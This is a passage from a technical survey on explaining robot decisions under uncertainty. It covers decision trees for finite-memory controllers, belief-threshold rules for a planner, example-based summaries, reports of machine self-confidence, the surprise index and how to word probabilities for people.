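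Two thresholds, the 41% and 81% from the previous section, describe the delivery robot's whole policy because its belief is a single number. But a belief over 6,561 states, as in one of the problems below, takes 6,560 numbers. Writing the policy in terms of past readings instead of beliefs doesn't make it shorter, since ten readings with two possible values each can form 1,024 different sequences.

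### Rules about named conditions

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy in words and answers questions about it. To answer "When do you do X?", the system needs a record of what the robot does in each state and a list of conditions that people have names for, such as "at the door" or "carrying a parcel". It finds all the states in which the robot does X, looks for a short combination of conditions that is true in those states and false in the others, and puts it into a sentence. The sentence resembles those that Feng and colleagues generate for failures, but it describes the robot's normal behaviour.

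The system works with controllers ranging from hand-written conditional logic to deep reinforcement learning. Hayes and Shah present it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults.

The list of conditions limits what the answers can explain. If the delivery robot's list contained only places, no rule could distinguish trips where it drives on from trips where it turns away. If the list also included the last camera reading, the robot could answer, "I take the long corridor when my camera has just shown the door as shut."

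That rule is correct, but it doesn't mention the initial 70% chance that the door is open. On a day when the chance is 30%, the robot would take the long corridor without looking, which would surprise a listener who had learned the rule. Adding a condition such as "the door is probably open" would cover both days, but someone would have to decide how high the chance must be to count as "probably".

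### Decision trees for a robot with a small memory

Another way to handle hidden facts is to give the robot a small memory. A *finite-state controller* has a few memory nodes, each of which specifies an action and a next node for every observation. For one trip, the delivery robot needs only three nodes, for "not looked yet", "looked and saw it open" and "looked and saw it shut".

The tables that define a controller soon become unreadable as the number of nodes and observations grows. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) turn these tables into decision trees, which are diagrams of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. Each node gets one tree for choosing an action and one for choosing the next node.

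In their introductory example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese but can see only which ways are open from its current cell, so many cells look alike. In one type of cell, the mouse goes up if it is in its first memory node and down if it is in its second. It switches nodes after reaching a cell with a different pattern of walls, from which it can work out enough about where it is. A map of arrows would need two arrows for that type of cell. The trees also show that the mouse never needs to know whether the way up is open, because none of their questions refer to it.

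The program starts from a finished controller. For each table, it builds a tree by picking the question that best separates entries with different results, splitting the table by the answer, and repeating this on both parts. It measures how mixed a part is by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the fraction of entries with each result. It keeps splitting until the entropy of every part is zero, meaning that all the results in each part agree, so the trees reproduce the controller's behaviour exactly.

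Most of the saving is in the trees for switching between nodes, because the tables behind them have an entry for each pair of current and next observations. These are five of the eleven problems in the first test set:

| Problem | Memory nodes | Actions: table rows → tree nodes | Switching: table rows → tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (6 × 6 grid) | 7 | 22 → 9 | 24 → 9 |
| Refuel (6 × 6 grid) | 5 | 50 → 39 | 555 → 45 |
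| Rocks | 52 | 627 → 740 | 22,634 → 3,578 |
| Avoid (smaller version) | 9 | 447 → 209 | 121,837 → 1,381 |
| Intercept (shorter range) | 5 | 575 → 289 | 176,714 → 19,551 |

Across all eleven, the trees for actions are on average 1.7 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for switching are 13.5 times smaller. In a second set of 29 problems, the averages are 1.7 and 5.5. Three of the controllers in that set have only one memory node, so they never switch and their switching tree is a single box, which in one case counts as a 4,912-fold reduction. Without these three controllers, the average for switching falls to about 3.8.

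A controller that a program has built backwards from the goal can be simplified further by having each node pass control only to the node built just before it, which passes it on if necessary. With ten nodes, this cuts the number of possible switches from 45 to 18. It raises the average reduction for switching in the first set from 13.5 to 16.4, but the reader has to follow control along a chain of nodes.

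Azeem and colleagues measure explainability only by the size of the trees and did not test the trees on people. They rely on earlier work, including a 2025 workshop paper by Verma and Shah, for the view that smaller trees are easier to understand. They also cite two 2025 papers on compact policies, one by Andriushchenko and colleagues on small trees for MDPs and one by Chakraborty and colleagues on decision diagrams.

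Size is at least a useful warning, since nobody will read a set of trees with 19,551 nodes, even though it is nine times smaller than the table it replaces. But a small tree can also fail to explain anything. In the obstacle problem, the robot can tell only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Each memory node contains a single direction, and the robot finds its way by counting steps: one south, three west, three south, then east to the exit. The trees don't check the surroundings, so the whole policy is in the order of the memory nodes.

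Azeem and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They could easily read English sentences off the trees, but the sentences didn't give an intuitive picture of the behaviour until a person interpreted them. In the refuelling problem, a rover has to cross a slippery grid without running out of fuel. Its first tree sends it south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall, which brings it back to the fuel station where it started. A human reader has to summarise this route as "we are going in circles".

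Even that summary doesn't explain why the rover goes round. A slip carries it two cells instead of one, and the next fuel station is two cells south and two cells east of the start. By the published description, the rover gets there only if it slips on both of its first two moves, so it keeps going round until that happens. The trees don't show this because they give only the action for each observation, without probabilities or values.

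Readers who want less detail can ignore the lower branches. Azeem and colleagues suggest that the frequent, simple cases are near the top, but the program counts each table entry once, however often the situation occurs. A situation that the robot meets every day may have only one entry and end up near the bottom, where a reader who stops early will miss it.

In the most complicated case, a plan for treating heart disease, some nodes choose between treatments at random. Azeem and colleagues admit these nodes are hard to interpret and recommend combining the trees with a doctor's judgement.

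### Thresholds on the belief

An online planner works out one action at a time, so it has no controller to convert, but its runs can be recorded as a series of beliefs and actions. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020) fit rules to such records in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, partly because an online planner may lack the information needed to answer "why this and not that?".

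Their main example is a robot that drives along a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, which gives the 6,561 states mentioned above. The robot can't see the obstructions directly, but on each segment it gets a reading that suggests whether there are any. It then picks one of three speeds. Driving faster earns more reward but makes a collision more likely.

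An expert first writes a rule with gaps, such as "drive fast when the chance that the segment is clear is at least x", and can add requirements, such as x being at least 90%. A solver then fills the gaps so that as few recorded decisions as possible break the rule. If several solutions do equally well, it takes the one closest to the recorded beliefs. After 69.5 seconds of work on 3,500 decisions, it produced a rule under which the robot drives fast if any of these conditions holds:

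- The segment is clear with a probability of at least 91.0%.
- The segment is heavily obstructed with a probability of at most 1.3%.
- The segment is clear with a probability of at least 83.8% and lightly obstructed with a probability of at least 13.2%.

Only 33 decisions break this rule. Some of them may be mistakes by the planner, while others may just show that the rule is approximate. To tell these apart, the program generates many beliefs that satisfy the rule and measures how far the belief behind each exception is from the nearest of them. It uses the Hellinger distance,

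H(P, Q) = √(Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)²) ÷ √2

which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. The program flags an exception when the distance is at least 0.1. Four of the 33 exceptions reached that limit. In all the examples below, the robot drove fast:

| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.353 | yes |
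| 67.8% | 22.8% | 9.4% | 0.139 | yes |
| 77.5% | 19.6% | 2.9% | 0.041 | no |
| 82.6% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 0.011 | no |

In the first row, the robot drove fast with almost no information about what lay ahead. Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately given the planner a wrong setting that can make it stop comparing actions too early. They count all four flagged decisions as unexpected behaviour. They had to judge these decisions by hand because nobody can compute the best policy for a problem this size.

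The thresholds depend on which runs the program uses. With a smaller record of 350 decisions, it lowered the 83.8% threshold in the last condition to 71.4%. It also did not flag a decision in that record to drive fast with exactly the belief in the second row of the table, because the decision's distance was now only 0.029. A robot that calls one of its own decisions unusual should therefore also report how many decisions it used for the comparison.

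Taken literally, the second condition also means that the robot drives fast when it is certain that the obstruction is light. The recorded runs may never have included such a belief, so the rule is poor evidence of what the planner would do then.

The distance test also seems to work in only one direction. If the robot moves slowly when the rule calls for high speed, its belief satisfies the rule, so the distance is close to zero and the program won't flag the decision, even though people would want to know about needless caution too.

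The method is easier to check on the Tiger problem, which has an exact solution. In this version, the agent hears the tiger behind the wrong door 15% of the time. For a planner with a badly wrong setting, the program found that the agent opens a door when it is at least 96.6% sure of finding the treasure there, and listens when it is at most 84.7% sure of either door. Hearing the tiger behind one door raises the agent's belief that the treasure is behind the other from 50% to about 85%, and hearing it there again raises the belief to about 97%. Sounds from opposite doors cancel out, so the rule can be stated as "I open a door once I've heard the tiger behind the other one at least two more times than behind this one."

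In that run, the planner sometimes opened a door when it was only 50% sure. The program flagged 637 of 2,659 decisions and identified every error without a false alarm. The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Across three levels of error, the program's average F1 score was between 0.98 and 1.00, while a general method for finding unusual data scored between 0.02 and 0.77. Mazzi and colleagues attribute the program's advantage to the expert's rule it started from, which the general method lacked.

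These tests concern finding faults in a planner. They do not show that a rule helps anyone understand the robot, although "I drive fast when I'm at least 91% sure the way is clear" is plainer than anything in the search behind the decision. The rule is also based only on the current segment, while the planner's decision also depends on the rest of the path and the elapsed time.

In a follow-up, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) use the fitted rules to stop the planner from choosing unexpected actions. This makes the rules a more reliable guide for people, because the robot has to follow them. But they may also block a good decision if the reason for it is something they leave out, such as a segment further along the path.

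### Showing selected moments

People can also learn how a robot behaves by watching examples. Choosing the examples is difficult because most of what a robot does is routine. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects them by how much the choice of action matters. Its program goes through recorded runs, calculates the difference between the action values of the best and worst actions in each state, and shows people what the agent did in the states where the difference was largest. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour.

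In the user study, participants judged the agents' abilities better from these summaries than from baseline summaries, and found these summaries more helpful. A variant that also avoids showing similar states improved their judgements further. These results are better evidence than a count of tree nodes, because participants had to use what they had seen. But judging how capable an agent is was an easier task than predicting what it will do next.

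For the delivery robot, the method would give these results:

| Decision | Best and worst option | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the door on arrival | 3.9 and 5.0 min | 1.1 min |
| Go ahead after "open" | 2.7 and 5.0 min | 2.3 min |
| Take the long corridor after "shut" | 5.0 and 8.2 min | 3.2 min |

The pause that puzzles bystanders ranks last, so a summary with room for two examples would leave it out. The two examples it kept would also be confusing as plain video, because they show the robot doing opposite things at the same door. When some facts are hidden from the robot, each example has to include what the robot believed at the time, for instance in a caption with the camera reading.

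Viewers also have to infer how the robot behaves in situations the examples don't show, and they may do so in different ways. Sakai and Nagai's survey cites research by Lage and colleagues in which the accuracy of a policy reconstructed from a summary depended on the method used to reconstruct it. A set of examples that suits one viewer may therefore mislead another. Viewers also can't tell from high-stakes examples how often such moments occur, as with the dangerous states that *xSRL* selects.

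### Steps that are essential but not urgent

Sakai and Nagai object to choosing moments by differences in action value, because a step can be essential for reaching the goal even when that difference is small. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key to get through a locked door. If it turns away just before reaching the key, it can turn back, which adds only a few moves. Turning the wrong way in an empty room adds about as many. The difference in value is small in both places, so it gives no reason to show the moment with the key.

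*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative that measures how hard it is to reach the goal without passing through a given state. For each state on the planned route, the program runs simulations in which it moves the robot away with a few random actions, then lets it follow its policy again. The state's *importance* is the share of runs in which the robot returns to that state before reaching the goal. This share approximates the causal effect that being able to take the best action in that state has on the probability of reaching the goal.

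In a grid with a key, a door and a goal, importance was high around those three points and lower elsewhere on the 20-step route. The program keeps a step if its importance is above the route's average and the next step's is below it. This left exactly three steps, "get the key", "go through the door" and "reach the goal".

It can shorten this list further if it knows which route the listener expects. It simulates that route, removes the steps the route already includes, and presents the first step that remains. For example, a listener who is wrong about where the door is would hear only about the door.

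Sakai and colleagues tested the method with 60 people, who could see only the nine squares in front of the simulated robot. For each of three routes, participants saw every step, only the selected steps, or steps chosen at random. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could predict the route, how concise the explanation was, and how good it was overall. The selected steps scored higher than random ones on all three questions, and higher than the full route on conciseness.

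The overall rating correlated strongly with whether people felt able to predict the route (r = 0.74) and hardly at all with conciseness (r = 0.08). Conciseness mattered only to people who felt they could predict the route well, whose average overall rating was 4.07 for explanations they found concise and 3.23 for the others. In the rest of the sample, the averages were 1.98 and 2.17. Sakai and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to understand the whole process should see every step.

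This gives reason to doubt that size measures how explainable a policy is, although the experiment used routes instead of trees. A shorter explanation was better only if it told people enough. The ratings are also limited because no one checked whether participants' predictions were right.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs many simulated runs for every state on the route. Sakai and colleagues describe this as a major constraint on real-world use, although the runs can be done in parallel. The results depend on the number of random moves, the threshold, and how accurately the robot's model predicts the world.

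This measure also misses some decisions. On a motorway, a few random moves carry the car past its exit, and the car can't return to the same point. The exit therefore gets a low importance score, although it is the one place where the driver has to act. For such cases, Sakai and colleagues suggest comparing the expected reward with and without the action, which is close to what Amir and Amir do. A robot could calculate both measures and show the moments that score high on either.

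Computing importance also requires the robot to see its state. When some facts are hidden from the robot, the natural replacement for the state is the robot's belief, but a belief almost never returns to exactly the same value. Once the delivery robot has looked at the door, driving back to where it started won't restore its original belief. The program would have to group similar beliefs, perhaps with thresholds like those of Mazzi and colleagues. Even then, it would not select the moment when the robot looks at the door, because the robot always arrives whether or not it looks.

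## Conveying what the robot does not know about how its world behaves

Explanations based on rules, trees or examples all take the planner's probabilities as given. But the delivery robot's estimate of a 20% chance of a crowd could come from 2 crowded trips in 10 or from 200 in 1,000, and 10 trips are much weaker evidence.

### Ten trips or a thousand

To work out how much weaker, the robot needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible crowd rates that represents what it believes before its first trip. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k crowded trips out of n, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a crowd rate c proportional to

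cᵏ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This curve is wide for ten trips and narrow for 1,000:

| Record | Average estimate | 95% range | Chance that the rate is above 37% | Chance that it is above 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crowded trips in 10 | 25% | 6% to 52% | 16% | under 2% |
| 200 crowded trips in 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The average estimate for ten trips is 25% because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra trips, one crowded and one clear.

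The last two columns show where the robot's choice would change. Driving straight to the short corridor takes an average of 3.7 + 3.5c minutes, where c is the crowd rate, and looking at the door first takes an average of 3.28 + 3.15c. The long corridor takes 5 minutes. Driving straight to the short corridor is faster on average than taking the long one only if the crowd rate is below 37%, but looking first is faster up to a rate of 55%.

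The ten trips support the robot's choice much better when it has a camera. Without one, it would have to choose between the corridors without looking first, with about a one in six chance that the long one is quicker on average. With the camera, the chance that the long corridor is better falls below 2%, so the robot knows enough to choose a plan. It still can't promise an arrival time, since looking first averages between 3.5 and 4.9 minutes across the 95% range.

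These figures depend on the prior, and using one that adds no extra trips lowers the 16% to 10%. The figures also assume that the crowd rate stays the same from trip to trip, so they would be unreliable for Mondays if all ten trips were on Sundays.

A good explanation gives the evidence, the threshold and what would change the decision: "I've met a crowd on two of my ten trips through here, so I don't really know how often it's busy. Checking the door is still my quickest plan unless it's crowded more than about half the time. If I met crowds on the next eight trips, I'd start taking the long corridor." Eight is the number of crowded trips in a row that would push the average estimate above the threshold. After 1,000 trips it would take 763, which gives a listener some idea of the strength of the evidence without a probability. (Long before the 763rd crowd, of course, the robot ought to suspect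 that the corridor has changed.)

The threshold also changes during a trip. Once the robot has spent its half-minute and the camera has shown an open door, the short corridor is the better choice unless the crowd rate is above 70%, so an explanation given then should use 70% rather than the earlier 55%.

The robot would be wrong to say that it stopped because it was unsure about crowds. Looking at the door reveals nothing about them, and a robot that knew the rate to be exactly 25% would stop too. Not knowing exactly how crowds behave does, however, limit how far anyone should trust the robot's reason for stopping.

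### What different planners can report

For some planners, uncertainty about how the world behaves is itself a reason to act. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the robot counts what followed each action and treats the counts as part of the state, so it can plan actions that improve its estimates. Suppose it had met crowds on six trips out of ten. Its average estimate of the crowding rate would be 58%, at which looking first takes 5.1 minutes, seven seconds longer than taking the long corridor. But there is a 39% chance that the true rate is below 55%, and a single clear trip would lower the estimate to 54% and make looking first the quicker choice. With hundreds of deliveries ahead, the robot may look first and accept the seven-second delay to learn more about how often it will meet crowds.

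The robot should then say, "I'm going this way partly to find out how often it's crowded. For this trip alone, the long way would be slightly quicker on average." To check whether learning is the reason, the program can recalculate the plan's value with the counts frozen, much as it tested the stop at the door with the camera switched off.

A robust planner compares actions by their worst case across its set of possible models. If the set contains every crowd rate in the 95% range, the worst case is 52%, and looking first is still the better choice at 4.9 minutes. If the engineers choose a 99% range instead, the range from the same ten trips extends up to 61%. Looking first then takes 5.2 minutes in the worst case, so the robot takes the long corridor.

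Such a robot could accurately say, "I can't rule out that the short corridor is crowded six times in ten, and I'm set to avoid the worst case." It should mention this setting because a person chose it, and choosing 95% would have sent the robot the other way. It must not say that the long corridor is quicker on average, because at the average estimate of 25%, looking first would save nearly a minute. Nor should it suggest that a crowd is likely. A planner that applies a different risk measure to its uncertainty, as in the work of Benyamine and colleagues, would likewise have to describe that measure.

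Robots that learn their dynamics with neural networks often train several networks on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. This lets a robot say, "Four of my five models favour the short corridor." That doesn't mean the choice has an 80% chance of being right, because the networks learned from largely the same trips and can all share one mistake. Their agreement is most dangerous in places where the robot has hardly been, so the robot should also say how much experience it has of similar places.

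### How the predictions would have to change

A robot can keep counts of what happens in a corridor it uses every day, but in a building it has never entered, it must judge from appearances which way is likely to lead to the goal. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, explains such choices. What lies round the corner is a hidden fact rather than part of the dynamics, but the robot's probability for it comes from a neural network trained on earlier journeys. The explanations help people find errors in what the network has learned.

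The robot chooses between *subgoals*, which are boundaries between the space it has seen and the space it hasn't. From a panoramic image, the network estimates three numbers for each subgoal: the probability P that exploring there leads to the goal, the expected cost R of reaching the goal if it does, and the expected cost E of exploring if it turns out to be a dead end. The expected cost of trying a subgoal is

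Q = D + P × R + (1 − P) × (E + cost of the best remaining option)

where D is the distance to the subgoal through space the robot already knows.

A shorter account of the work, *explainable navigation under uncertainty* (2021), describes a robot that overestimated the probability that a classroom led to the goal. As an invented example, suppose a robot stands between a classroom and a hallway that is certain to reach the goal in 30 metres. The goal is 10 metres away if there is a way through the classroom, but if there isn't, the robot travels 10 metres before it is back at the hallway. If P is the probability of a way through, trying the classroom first takes an average of 10P + (1 − P)(10 + 30), or 40 − 30P metres. With P at 60%, that is 22 metres, so the robot goes in. It can explain, "I gave the classroom a 60% chance of leading through, and I'd have taken the hallway if I'd given it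 less than one in three."

With a dozen subgoals and three estimates for each, many different changes would reverse the choice. Stein's program finds one by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps. Each step reduces the difference between the expected cost of the action the person asked about and that of the action the robot chose, until the difference reaches zero. The explanation lists how the estimates changed. To keep it short, the program ranks the estimates by how much they contribute to reducing the difference, bases the adjustment on only the top few (four in most of the tests), and inserts these into sentence templates.

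All the estimates depend on the same parameters, so changing the ones listed in the explanation also changes the ones it leaves out. Stein considers the explanation accurate anyway, because adjusting the network until the listed estimates reach their new values would change the choice. But a listener will think those four changes alone are enough, and they may not be. The program could check by recalculating Q with only the four new values and, if the choice stays the same, adding others to the explanation.

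Stein tested the explanations without human participants, by using them to train the robot. At each decision in the training data, an oracle that could see the whole map picked the right subgoal, and the network took one step of the explanation procedure towards that choice. If the top four estimates carried too little information to correct a decision, a robot trained in this way should navigate badly. These are the average distances over 1,000 new journeys in each of two simulated settings:

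| Planner | Mazes with a marked route | University buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, treats unseen space as open | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learning without explanation steps | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Explanation steps with all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Explanation steps with four estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 |

The improvement in the mazes is less impressive than it looks. Ordinary training on whether each subgoal led to the goal would have been enough there, so Stein cut the weight of that training to a fortieth for all the learned planners to show what the explanation steps contributed. The buildings, which come from more than 100 real floor plans, are a fairer test. In them, training with four estimates made the robot's journeys 9.1% shorter than without learning, and training without explanation steps made them 5.1% shorter.

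Stein then took the 50 journeys through buildings on which the four-estimate robot had done worst compared with the planner that doesn't learn. At the start of the longest stretch of bad decisions, the program generated an explanation for the oracle's choice, and the robot kept the adjusted network for the rest of the journey. This succeeded on 37 journeys with four estimates and on 43 with all of them. The average distance fell from 124.2 to 93.8 and 92.8, respectively. The planner that doesn't learn averaged 85.1 on the same journeys, so the corrections removed most of the extra distance.

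The corrections came from an oracle that already knew the right answer. A person reading "I gave the classroom 60%" has to judge whether 60% was too high, and Stein leaves the question of whether people can do this to future studies. The number may also mislead them. Stein notes that a robot sometimes navigates better with inflated probabilities, which keep it from dismissing a possible route too early, but a listener would take them for real forecasts. The explanation includes the threshold from the ten-trip example but not the evidence, and the network produces the same kind of number whether its training data contained hundreds of similar classrooms or none.

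### Reports of self-confidence

Instead of explaining one choice, a robot can tell people how well it expects to do a task before they rely on it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call this *machine self-confidence* and divide it into five factors:

- how good the results should be, if the model is right
- how close the robot's planner comes to a better one with more time or computing power
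- how well the model's predictions match what happens
- whether the robot is planning for the task the user had in mind
- how the robot has done on this and similar tasks before

The division matters because each kind of low confidence calls for a different response. In one simulated case, the expected results got the lowest possible score because the planner had not finished computing its policy. Someone who saw only that score might have abandoned a manageable route, even though the planner just needed more time to finish.

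*Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) gives the formula for the first factor. The user sets a minimum acceptable result. The program calculates how far outcomes beat that minimum on average and how far they fall short of it on average, then divides the first number by the second and converts the ratio to a fixed scale. If the delivery robot looks first and the limit is six minutes, it beats the limit by 2.42 minutes on average and misses it by 0.33, a ratio of 7.3. Trips that miss the limit count as zero in the first average, and trips that beat it count as zero in the second. With a limit of five minutes, the ratio is 2.6.

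Unlike a probability of success, the ratio reflects how badly a trip can go, but it is easy to misread. In one of the studies below, participants learned that "fair" confidence meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. The delivery robot has a nearly equal chance of arriving within five minutes or taking longer (50.4% versus 49.6%), but its ratio of 2.6 is far from even because its early trips are very early.

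The largest user study had 255 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each decided whether to send out a delivery truck that had to avoid a pursuer on a road network. A successful delivery earned one point, a failed one lost a point, and keeping the truck at home cost a quarter of a point. The best rule was therefore to send it whenever its chance of success was above 37.5%. Participants saw a rating of the expected results, a rating of the planner's quality, both or neither. According to Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, either rating or both had a strong positive effect on the score and a weaker one on trust, and made hardly any difference to how long people took. (They give the number of decisions per person as 40, while McGinley and Ahmed give 30.)

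The program in that study assumed that its model was perfect. Its ratings therefore reflected the randomness of outcomes and the limits of the planner, but not ignorance of the dynamics, so a robot with a badly wrong model could have reported "very good" confidence.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, come closer to that problem because some of their robots gave unreliable reports. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot past craters, which ended the task, and debris, which threw the robot off course. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". In half of the design, the report was based on 100 simulated runs, and in the other half the program picked it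 at random.

Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic for 904 tasks gives about 0.15, which is usually considered small. Part of the drop in failures was matched by a rise in aborted tasks. Aborting may have been sensible, since it left a participant with two of the five available points and was therefore the better choice when success was less than 40% likely. Trust rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

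People let the robot drive more when it reported high confidence and took over more when it reported low confidence. Nobody had told them whether the robot's reports were accurate, and they tended to respond the same way in either case. This is the strongest argument against letting a robot report confidence that it hasn't checked.

Even the simulation-based reports seem to have been wrong for some robots. In one condition, the robot ignored its policy half the time and moved at random. According to the published description, its simulated runs still followed the policy, so its reports would have overstated how well it drove. Conlon and colleagues don't give separate results for people who received simulation-based reports from this robot, the case closest to a robot that doesn't know its own dynamics.

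### When observations stop matching the model

To notice such a fault, a robot has to compare its predictions with what happens. Israelsen and colleagues suggest recording each state, action and result, then calculating how probable the record is under the model. At a crowd rate of 20%, for example, the probability of six or more crowded trips in the next ten is less than 1%. If the delivery robot sees that many, it should doubt the 20% figure, just as it should doubt its camera after repeated errors. Because the test needs a record, Israelsen and colleagues point out, a truck can't run it before its first delivery in a new road network, when the model is most likely to be wrong.

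For a check during the task itself, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use the *surprise index*. This is the total probability of everything the model considered less likely than what the robot observed:

SI(e) = Σ p(x), over all x with p(x) < p(e)

An index near 1 means the observation was typical, and an index near 0 means almost no observation would have been more surprising. When the index falls to 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from where it is now and reports its new confidence.

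In one simulation, a robot made deliveries on a 50-by-50 grid with craters and with dust that disturbed its movements. After ten steps, the program moved these obstacles without telling the robot. Across 100 attempts per condition, a robot that checked for surprises and could switch to another destination made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed its confidence only at the start. When the obstacles stayed in place, the two did equally well. In a separate test, the robot's reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose again when they vanished.

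In this experiment, the robot did not know where the obstacles were, but its model of how it moves was identical to the simulator's. Repeating the simulation worked because the robot added the obstacles it had just seen and everything else in the model was right. If a wheel had broken, the robot would have noticed that it was in the wrong place, but it would still have simulated the rest of the trip with two good wheels and again reported too much confidence. A robot whose model of its motion may be wrong needs to widen its estimates after a surprise, or at least say, "I'm not moving the way I expected, so don't rely on my forecast."

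The index also produces false alarms. Even with a perfect model, a continuous measurement scores below 0.05 one time in 20, so a robot that monitors two independent measurements would raise an alarm on about one step in ten. That hardly matters if an alarm only triggers a new calculation, but a person who heard about every alarm would soon stop listening. The index can also be misleadingly low when there are only a few possible outcomes. The delivery robot's 10.5-minute trip has an index of 0 because it is the least likely outcome in the robot's model, although it happens on 6% of trips and is just bad luck. Including the probability of the observed outcome itself would raise the index to 0.06.

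Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) extend the method in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*. They derive an exact formula for the surprise index when measurements follow a joint normal distribution, and use it to check whether a simulated spacecraft is keeping to its orbit. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* also extends the method, using the lowest index among the monitored measurements to score the model's quality. It tests the score on simulated and real robots, but involves people only in a small demonstration.

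The same work allows the model to be a neural network that has learned how the world behaves, and *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies confidence reports to an uncrewed aircraft that learns. The comparison with reality is more necessary with a learned model, because the aircraft would calculate its confidence from simulated flights, which may also be wrong once it is outside the conditions it trained in.

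A robot could signal its doubt through movement instead of words. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) finds that research on this has looked mostly at hesitation and seldom distinguishes, for example, between seeking information and withdrawing. It also notes that a robot may be physically able to do a task but unsure of what it sees. Hesitation would be a poor signal for the delivery robot, because a bystander couldn't tell its usual pause at the door from one that means its wheels aren't responding as expected.

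### Events that the model leaves out

The delivery robot's model includes doors and crowds, but not burst pipes, fire drills or someone moving the robot to another floor. The model gives these events a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, whatever the camera shows.

Worse, a reading that the robot's model cannot explain may make the robot more confident. Suppose workmen hang a plastic sheet across the doorway, and the camera produces an image that, under the observation model, has a probability of one in a million if the door is open and one in a billion if it is shut. Bayes' rule compares only these two possibilities, so the belief that the door is open jumps from 70% to 99.96%. A robot that put this belief into words would say it was practically certain. The sign of trouble is the overall probability of the reading, which Bayes' rule divides by and which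 is less than one in a million here. Most explanations never use that number. A robot should check it before reporting any belief and, when it is tiny, say that the reading doesn't look like anything it knows.

Designers can also list the assumptions built into the robot's model. In Cao, Gautam and colleagues' *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, the robot assesses its own performance by tracking how well such assumptions hold. The robot can then name the problem in its explanation. "I assume that my camera works, and it disagrees with my other sensors" is more useful than a low confidence figure. The scouting robot that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018, whose model did not allow for broken sensors, could have said this if someone had listed the assumption. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*,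 add another model that evaluates the robot's self-assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, this added model was very good at separating successes from failures, even when the original assessment was not.

No list of what the robot doesn't know will be complete. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can establish whether a model covers everything relevant to a task. In their delivery problem, the pursuers might start waiting in ambush to save fuel, but the truck's model doesn't allow for this. The truck could learn of the change only from its own trips or from other trucks.

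A robot can still work out how bad an unknown event would have to be to make its choice wrong. Looking first saves the delivery robot 1.09 minutes compared with taking the long corridor, and it ends up in the short corridor on 69% of trips. Suppose an event its model leaves out could delay it by half an hour in the short corridor but never in the long one. The long corridor would be the better choice if this happened on more than about one in 19 passes through the short corridor.

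The robot's experience limits how common the unknown event can be. If the event happens with probability q on each pass, the chance of n passes without it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for q of 26% after ten uneventful passes and 0.3% after 1,000. After 1,000 passes, the robot need not change its plan because of the half-hour delay, as long as the building stays the same. After only ten, it should say, "Nothing has ever held me up for long in there, but I've only been through ten times. If you know of something that could, send me the long way."

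## Wording and drawing probabilities so that people read them correctly

After a robot calculates a probability, it still has to choose how to express it. The delivery robot could express its belief that the door is open as "probably open", as 70%, as seven visits in ten, or as a picture of ten doors with seven open. People understand some of these forms better than others. In *Probability Information in Risk Communication*, Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2009) reviewed the research because recommendations were scattered across many fields and formats. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, weather forecasts, bus times and official statistics, and little comes from robots.

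### Words such as "likely"

A robot can say "likely" in passing, and people can follow it without arithmetic. But in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) cite a large body of research showing that people attach different probabilities to the same word. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* reports that Bartneck and Moltchanova compared phrases such as "almost certainly" with numerical probabilities and found a systematic but imperfect match.

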